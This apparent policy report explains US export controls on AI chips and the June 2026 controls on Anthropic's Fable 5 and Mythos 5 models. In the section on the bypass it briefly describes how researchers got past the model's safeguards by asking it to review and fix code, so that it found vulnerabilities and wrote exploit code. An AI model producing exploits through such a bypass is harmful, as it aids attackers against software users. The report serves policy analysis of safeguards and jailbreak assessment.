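When BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, it called the old standard insufficient to protect national security. BIS cited no evidence in either suspension notice that subsidiaries had become less likely to divert goods, and it said in both that it had not considered the public comments on the rule. A subsidiary's ability to buy US goods now depends partly on negotiations in which it has no role.

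### Two ownership examples

Suppose two Chinese companies, A and B, are both on the Entity List. Company A holds 30% of a data-centre operator in Poland, company B holds 25%, and unrelated Polish investors hold the remaining 45%. The operator is not on any list, and exporting advanced chips to Poland does not require a licence because of location alone, so whether a sale to the operator needs one depends on who owns it.

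Under the Entity List alone, the operator is unrestricted because it is a separate company that BIS has not named. Under the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions would apply because the two listed owners' shares add up to 55%, even though neither owner has a majority. If BIS treated company A more strictly than company B, the operator would get company A's terms, even if the two owners' shares were swapped.

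The result of the headquarters test is less certain. The guidance refers to an "ultimate parent company" but doesn't specify whether to add several owners' shares together. If a parent must hold a majority, the operator has no parent, and the test applies to its own headquarters in Poland. The operator could then buy advanced chips without a licence unless the exporter found another reason to apply for one.

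Suppose company A owns 60% of a Polish holding company. The holding company owns 50% of a second data-centre operator, and an unrelated Polish company owns the other half. Under the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions would pass to the holding company because company A owns at least half of it, and then to the operator because the restricted holding company owns half of it. Cleary Gottlieb compare this approach to a light switch because each company in the chain is either restricted or not.

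The Affiliates Rule tests each link separately instead of multiplying the percentages, so the restrictions reach the second operator even though company A's economic interest in it is only 30% (60% of 50%). A chain of four 50% holdings would extend the restrictions to a company in which the listed owner had an interest of just 6.25%. But if company A owned 49% of the holding company and the holding company owned all of the operator, company A would have a 49% interest in the operator, and the restrictions would reach neither company.

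| Polish company | Entity List alone (in force) | Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Headquarters test for advanced chips (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator owned 30% by A and 25% by B | Unrestricted | Restricted, at 55% combined | Probably unrestricted, since no Chinese company has a majority |
| Holding company owned 60% by A | Unrestricted | Restricted | Licence required |
| Operator owned 50% by the holding company | Unrestricted | Restricted | Unclear, since the guidance doesn't say whether half is enough |

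The results would also change if the owners came from elsewhere. If companies A and B were listed firms based in Turkey, the Affiliates Rule would treat all three Polish companies the same way, but the headquarters test would restrict none of them. If company A were a Chinese firm that BIS had never listed, the Affiliates Rule would not apply to the holding company, but the headquarters test would.

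The two rules also cover different goods, since Entity List restrictions usually extend well beyond advanced chips. A listed Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Poland can therefore buy many US products today without a licence, but it needs one for an AI server.

Under the Affiliates Rule, a small shareholder could greatly affect which restrictions a company faces. Cleary Gottlieb describes a company owned 45% by a listed military end user and 10% by a company on the Entity List. Together the two stakes exceed 50%, so the company would face the broader restrictions that apply to the 10% owner. If that owner were one of certain listed Huawei companies, some products made outside the United States could also need a licence. Without another restricted owner, the 10% stake would at most be a reason for further checks.

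### How can a buyer in China qualify for H200-class chips?

Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security vets individual buyers inside an embargoed country. An application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter provides evidence about the chips, the buyer and the buyer's customers.

The chips must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. They must also stay below the limit on total processing performance, and their maximum speed for exchanging data with memory must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The memory limit matters because slow memory can leave a fast processor waiting for data.

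Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so chips made abroad must first enter the United States, where a laboratory checks their performance. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, and companies from embargoed countries may not control it. It may have no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee. Instead of testing every chip, it can test a representative sample that it selects itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it then can't get case-by-case review until they find another.

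The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. The same exclusions apply to anyone who would use the chips remotely. The buyer has to describe how it screens its customers and secures its site, and the exporter passes this information to BIS.

If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to disclose its planned Chinese customers before it received the chips.

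Other conditions apply to the models that customers train on the chips. Cloud providers and their users may not transfer the weights to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give prohibited military users or companies on the Entity List remote access to the models. Without these conditions, an approved company could train a model and then let a barred organisation use it.

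Some conditions, such as the protection of US orders and the 50% limit on shipments to China and Macau, do not depend on the buyer's trustworthiness. The exporter must also show that the sale will not take factory capacity away from chips for US users. BIS measures the 50% limit against the total computing power of the same product shipped to US customers since it went on sale. If US customers had received 400,000 units of a chip, up to 200,000 could go to China and Macau. A careful buyer could still miss out because other buyers had used up the limit, and a chip designed only for the Chinese market could not qualify because it would have no US sales.

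The rule gives BIS much more information about buyers than a flat refusal would, but that information varies in quality. An independent laboratory checks the hardware, while the evidence about customers and remote users comes mainly from the seller and buyer, who both want the sale. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule does not require an independent auditor to visit the data centre or confirm who is using the chips after delivery.

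## Why was the framework rescinded, and what replaced it?

The framework's caps never limited anyone's purchases. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements, but two days earlier BIS announced it would not enforce them. The text stayed in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for another 18 months. On 19 November 2026 BIS removed most of it and introduced narrower controls, aimed mainly at five countries and at overseas data centres with Chinese customers.

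### The decision of May 2025

BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the framework's requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who leads BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the framework. In another statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement.

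Nvidia was the most notable of the AI companies that spoke out against the framework, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. Nvidia had a direct commercial interest because the caps limited how many of its chips most countries could buy. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from US partners and allies.

The size of the burden is hard to judge. BIS had expected only about 800 additional submissions from the whole framework, but that figure does not cover the cost of tracing customers' parent companies or securing data centres. The May announcement contained no estimate of the cost or the lost innovation. The diplomatic complaint was better founded, because the framework publicly ranked friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland below 18 others. Still, BIS could have moved those countries into the favoured group while keeping the tiers.

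The argument for the framework was mainly about security, and the Biden administration had called it necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. Without a worldwide licence requirement, BIS had to rely more on sellers to notice problems.

### Guidance in place of caps

On the day of the announcement, BIS issued three guidance documents, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises. One concerned chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. A supplier could need a licence if it knew that a customer would use the chips for such training and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A licence could also be needed if a customer that already had the chips switched to such work, or if Americans supported it.

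The condition about weapons and military intelligence did not cover most commercial work. For example, the guidance did not require a licence if a Malaysian cloud company bought 5,000 chips to train a shopping assistant for a firm in Beijing. The supplier also had little reason to ask what else the firm might do with the model.

A second document was a checklist for spotting diversion. Kharon counts 11 warning signs and seven recommended checks in it, such as finding out who owns a customer, whether the delivery address is a home, and what the customer's data centre can do. BIS recommended the checks for new customers, especially those outside a group of mostly US-allied countries, and said that a customer's unwillingness to answer could itself be a warning sign.

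The last document dealt with Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumed that companies had made these chips in violation of US export controls, because the chips probably depended on US software, technology or equipment. General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing in goods connected with a violation. A company that bought, stored or serviced the chips without authorisation therefore took a legal risk, although BIS said it would not pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to test it. The risk made Huawei's chips a less attractive alternative for countries whose chip imports the framework would have capped.

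### Eighteen months of unenforced rules

BIS had announced a rescission but had not carried it out. It wrote that it had "announced" the rescission in the web version of its statement and "initiated" one in the PDF version. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in January 2026, when BIS eased its policy on H200-class exports to China, that the formal rescission still had not happened, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that it had not happened by the middle of the year.

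In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. The question mattered because the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress can then use special procedures to strike the rule down.

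The Commerce Department replied that it had only begun to replace the framework and had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO accepted the first point but not the second in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026). It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final decision and that the framework "remains legally in effect". But it found that the non-enforcement policy was final, because Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the framework against anyone and had not invited comments or described any further step that might change the policy. GAO concluded that the policy was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress.

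BIS did not start enforcing the framework after this decision, but the law had not changed, so a company that shipped advanced chips to India without a licence was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to weigh the risks in deciding how far to comply.

Exporters also could not simply ignore the framework, because BIS had used it to rewrite existing rules as well as to add new ones. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear whether the parts that had codified older guidance were still valid. The most serious doubt was about the headquarters test, which BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026, so exporters had a year in which they could interpret the requirements differently. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy high-end chips, including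 Nvidia's Blackwell generation, without the required licences. A BIS spokesperson said the requirements had been in place since 2023.

This gap is only weak evidence that the United States needed the tiers, because it resulted from how BIS withdrew the framework. A prompt formal rescission that returned the headquarters test to its previous place could have prevented the gap.

### The draft that BIS withdrew

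In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS had planned to rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a more streamlined one. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations before publication received a final rule from BIS, entitled "AI Action Plan Implementation", on 26 February 2026. The same site's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS withdrew it on 13 March.

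The draft reportedly tied a buyer's obligations to the size of its computing cluster and to foreign investment in the United States, but BIS did not publish the text. Cluster size is reasonable to regulate because 100,000 chips can train a more powerful model than 1,000 can, whoever owns them. An investment condition is harder to defend on security grounds because it would favour buyers or governments with money to spend in the United States, and such spending is weak evidence that they will keep the chips from being diverted.

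Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a narrower follow-up rule that the administration might share with industry as soon as September.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the new rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order on terminology.

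The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible chip diversion. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Reports of a rule on remote access had appeared months earlier, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its basic aim. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step towards closing gaps that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

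BIS's rule rescinded the framework's worldwide licence requirement, which also ended the national caps. It also removed several licence exceptions and the control on closed model weights. But as Morrison Foerster explains, BIS kept two parts of the framework.

One licence exception covers companies that develop, manufacture or store advanced chips. It matters to Malaysian factories that assemble AI servers, because Malaysia is one of the countries for which BIS now requires a licence.

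BIS also kept the framework's extension of US jurisdiction to chips made abroad with US technology, wherever they are shipped. Before the framework, jurisdiction over these chips depended partly on their destination. If BIS had reversed the extension, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Singapore might have fallen outside US jurisdiction, and the new licence requirement for Singapore would not have applied to it.

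### Licences based on destination

BIS replaced the worldwide requirement by restoring the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:1 consists of countries that raise national security concerns. Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and has included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Group D:5 is the arms-embargo list. Many countries are in more than one group.

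BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which in its view present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

The new rule is far more permissive for much of the framework's middle group. Switzerland, Poland and India face neither a cap nor a licence requirement based on location. The five named countries also have no cap, but most large buyers there need a licence.

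Sales in the five countries need no licence under this provision if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Allies had better terms under the framework, which let companies from 18 partners get many of the same privileges as American ones. Under the new rule, a sale to a Japanese cloud company building in Malaysia needs a licence, but a sale to its American competitor does not if the supplier files the reports.

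The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had criticised the framework for downgrading dozens of countries, and it has now publicly named five as unusually risky. It has also warned the rest that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Such countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also add the companies or people involved to the Entity List.

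### How the data-centre control works

Destination rules alone would let a Chinese company rent chips in any country for which BIS requires no licence. The data-centre control addresses this by making suppliers consider who will use the chips remotely.

A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The control applies wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it, and covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case.

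The control also applies when the use of the chips changes. Suppose a data centre in Osaka buys 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for Japanese customers and two years later offers 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The chips stay in Osaka, but the EAR treat the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence before it provides the service. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

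US export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if its controlled American content is below a certain share of its value, but BIS does not allow suppliers to use that threshold for products containing these chips.

Operators also can't avoid the control by splitting a customer's work among linked sites. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centres", meaning sites connected by a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo, the total of 800 is over the threshold if the sites are linked, but each is below it if they run independently. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves customers from embargoed countries.

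BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The same chips can train a large language model, so the exemption depends entirely on how the customer uses them.

The control does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka could therefore still try to rent them in Virginia, unless another rule prevents it.

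### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

The H100's speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of about 15,824 (989 × 16), so the 15,825 per chip behind the framework's caps works here too. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 758.3

A data centre could provide up to 758 H100s to such customers without crossing the threshold. The number is smaller for faster chips. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 333 of them.

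This threshold is less than half of what one customer could have received each year under the framework's small-order exception, and about 1.5% of a country's default cap. It is also far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the framework's control on model weights began.

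The low figure makes more sense if BIS is also concerned about smaller models or about running finished ones, which takes much less computing power than training them. BIS mentions both training and running advanced models among its reasons for the rule. A low threshold also limits how much computing power a company can get by renting from several unconnected data centres, since each could provide only a few hundred chips without a licence.

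Morrison Foerster's description suggests that BIS would add together the computing power used by all customers from embargoed countries. If so, ten Chinese start-ups that rent 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold. The firm identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for public comments.

### The 90-day deadline

Some data centres were already providing this much computing power to companies from embargoed countries. BIS gave them 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by the deadline, so applying in time may not be enough if BIS is slow to decide.

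BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones because suppliers already needed a licence to ship the same chips to these customers. But the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing that data centres were free to offer such remote access before the new rule. Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

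The dispute affects existing contracts. An operator that signed a three-year contract with a Chinese customer in 2025 may have acted lawfully at the time, but it now risks its future supply of American chips unless it gets a licence, ends the service or reduces it below the threshold.

### Which parts judge countries, and which judge entities?

The rule also affects chip factories, which must presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a restricted AI chip unless they can overcome that presumption in one of several permitted ways. BIS has now removed some of those ways for designers that are located in a country facing a licence requirement, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. This change applies to designers that BIS has not approved or authorised, so a company's own status can still outweigh its location.

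| Part of the rule | What determines the result | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and the five named countries | Where the chips are going | Country |
| Exclusion for American companies in the five countries | US headquarters or parent, and reports from the supplier | Country, applied to companies |
| Data-centre control | Customer's headquarters or parent, amount of computing power, and use | Country, applied to customers, with limits on amount and use |
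| Review of data-centre licence applications | Facts of each case | Mainly entity |
| Presumption for chip factories | Designer's location or parent, unless BIS has approved the designer | Country, with approval by name |
| Consequences for evasion | A government's tolerance of evasion, or a company's part in it | Country or entity |

Under most of the rule, BIS decides by country who needs a licence and then looks at individual organisations. A company's conduct matters more than it did under a fixed national cap, but only once the company or its supplier has applied for a licence.

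Under the framework, a Malaysian owner of the 60,000-chip campus in Malaysia would have exceeded the national cap with an ordinary licence. That owner still needs a licence, but there is no longer a cap. An American owner can receive the chips without a licence if its supplier files the reports. A Chinese-owned campus still needs a licence under the headquarters test.

The American owner loses its advantage if it rents 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese AI developer. It would need a licence for that service because the data-centre control applies separately from the requirement for Malaysia and does not exempt American operators. It would not need one under the same control if the customer were a Chinese online shop that used the chips only to recommend products.

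## What happened when export controls were applied to AI models?

The November 2026 rule on remote computing works by controlling chips. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department went further by controlling remote use of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department first sorted users by nationality, then exempted a list of organisations, and finally dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic took on new duties. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the order as the US government's first use of export controls to pull a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

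| From | Export rule | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | No special licence requirement | General public | A small number of partners |
| 12 June | Licence for use by any foreign person | None | None |
| 26 June | Exemption for named organisations, Mythos 5 only | None | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | No special licence requirement | General public, from 1 July | A set of US organisations, with others under discussion |

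### The executive order of 2 June

The government was already building a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models. In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up a more regular process.

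The agencies had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Developers and officials would then choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences.

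The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the general public could wait longer than that. Trusted partners, like validated end users, get access through advance approval, but the executive order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no voting procedure.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. That limit applied only to that section, so the Commerce Department still had its powers under export law, and it used them ten days later.

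### The nationality rule of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Only the safeguards prevented Fable 5's users from accessing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

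Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, and Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

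The order was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. But the licence requirement covered foreign persons from every country, including those Anthropic employed in the United States.

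The order would have let Americans keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

Sorting users by nationality would have been difficult even with more time. Because export rules exempt US permanent residents, Anthropic might have needed to check immigration status as well as citizenship. It would also have had to check the staff of its corporate customers, who may hold many nationalities. The law firm Steptoe points out that global firms might have to base lawyers' and staff members' access to a tool on their citizenship rather than their role.

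The order shut out harmless foreigners along with dangerous ones, and the shutdown cut off every American user as well. It also cut off the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time. Even a working nationality check would have admitted an American citizen who was helping a foreign intelligence service.

### How serious was the bypass?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The examples Anthropic had seen were minor vulnerabilities that were already public.

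Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have used one of the other models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back on the market. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

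The tests also don't show whether someone could have found a broader bypass. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one thing it should refuse, from a universal one, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found any universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, but Anthropic thought people would probably find some eventually. That possibility supports some caution, but it applies to every developer. Anthropic warned that if a government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, it would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

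### The partner list of 26 June

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another that exempted organisations named in an annex, along with their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the exemption covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

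The exemption replaced a test of each person with a test of the employer. A Canadian engineer could now use Mythos 5 at a listed power company but not at an unlisted start-up. Anthropic no longer needed to know the nationality of a listed organisation's staff and only had to check its customers against the list. By 30 June, it had restored access for a set of US organisations.

This design cost less to run, but Fable 5 stayed off, so the general public and most businesses gained nothing. Foreign organisations did not benefit either. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that, before the June releases, the company had announced it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

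Semafor also reports that US officials worried that Mythos had reached partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Denying that company access because of its links would be an entity-level decision. Limiting the first list to US institutions was closer to a country rule, because it also excluded foreign partners that had prompted no such concern.

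Lutnick based this exemption on his own finding that appropriate safeguards were in place, whereas the committee that approves validated end users needs a unanimous vote of several departments. He could therefore act quickly, but he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a listed hospital or bank had little assurance that its access would last.

### The commitments of 30 June

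In a letter dated 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older model Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

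Anthropic accepts many of these errors on purpose. It sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin around the dangerous ones, so a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the harmless requests in that margin. Anthropic believes this happened in the Amazon case. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

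Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would let officials test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Separately, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker must add, and how easily others could find it. In June the government and Anthropic had no such agreed measure, which made it harder to settle whether one narrow bypass justified a worldwide restriction.

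Under the new arrangement for Fable 5, the government no longer sorted users, and the developer had to judge requests instead. The classifier applies the same test to every user, so it can refuse a hospital's security team that wants to probe its own network while helping a foreign intelligence officer with a spreadsheet. This approach is suited to dangers that come from particular uses of a model, but it would do little for a government that wanted to deny a rival country the general economic benefits of AI.

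It is hard to tell how much the government gained from the commitments. Anthropic's announcement included no penalties for breaking them, and some of the commitments continued work that the company had been doing with the government for nearly two years. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* attributes the withdrawal to both the commitments and the stronger filters.

The June controls, including the licence requirement behind the Mythos 5 partner list, stopped legally binding Anthropic at the end of the month, but the list remained in place. Anthropic kept working with the government to decide which other organisations could have the model.

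### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities in the first letter, according to Mayer Brown. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the main law behind the EAR), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a provision of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

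Both depend on treating the model as something export law covers. The 2025 framework had controlled model weights, but the June order applied to the models themselves. In the Act, "technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a particular item. A general-purpose model fits that definition less easily than instructions for making a jet-engine part do, and Lutnick did not identify any item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to AI models like these.

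Even if a model is controlled technology, the government would have to show that using it remotely is an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets back an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Some answers might contain controlled technical information, but that would be a reason to restrict those answers rather than all use of the model by foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover mere use.

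Another weakness of the provision on military intelligence is that it concerns particular countries, and no earlier order had used it to require licences for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services. The section on emerging technologies is a better basis for a worldwide rule, provided that the model counts as technology.

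Mayer Brown also suggests a narrower reading, in which BIS was responding to the offensive capabilities of two models and was not claiming power over AI models in general. On that reading, the order would be less of a precedent for other developers, but it would still conflict with BIS's earlier advice.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress on 30 June 2026, would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since lawmakers sometimes write bills to settle doubts about existing law. BIS avoided the question in its November rule by requiring licences for the chips.

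Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June. Its platform relied on Fable 5, and its software team included Canadians working in Canada. A rule based on the location of a company's headquarters would have allowed Legion access as an American company, but the nationality rule excluded its Canadian developers, and the shutdown cut off everyone else at the company. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block during the case.

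The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. Courts sometimes continue such a case if the government is likely to repeat its action, but no ruling appears to have followed. The withdrawal left both cited provisions in place, so the Commerce Department could try the same argument again.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos 5 exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners only. OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that officials had asked it to start with a few "trusted partners" whose identities it had shared with the government. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service.

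OpenAI was following a request, since the government had not put GPT-5.6 under export controls. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then, which showed what could happen to a developer the government considered unresponsive. It is also unclear who gave final approval to the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation, while Semafor calls them government-approved.

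OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, and no foreign user had to prove their nationality.

### The review process since July

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration had begun deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

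The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, and decided not to publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reconstructs its contents from people familiar with the process and other press reports. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

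A developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, preferably when it is almost ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration review it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. During that time, limits also apply to the developer's own employees. These limits would address a gap in rules that cover only customers, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

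Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Some observers think this helps smaller developers because they face fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Leaving open models out also weakens the security case, since their developers can't withdraw them after release the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

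The framework remains formally voluntary, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". The events of June give that description some support. Developers have agreed to reviews that no law requires, knowing that the Commerce Department once took two models off the market with a single letter. But the framework places no known licence requirement on users.

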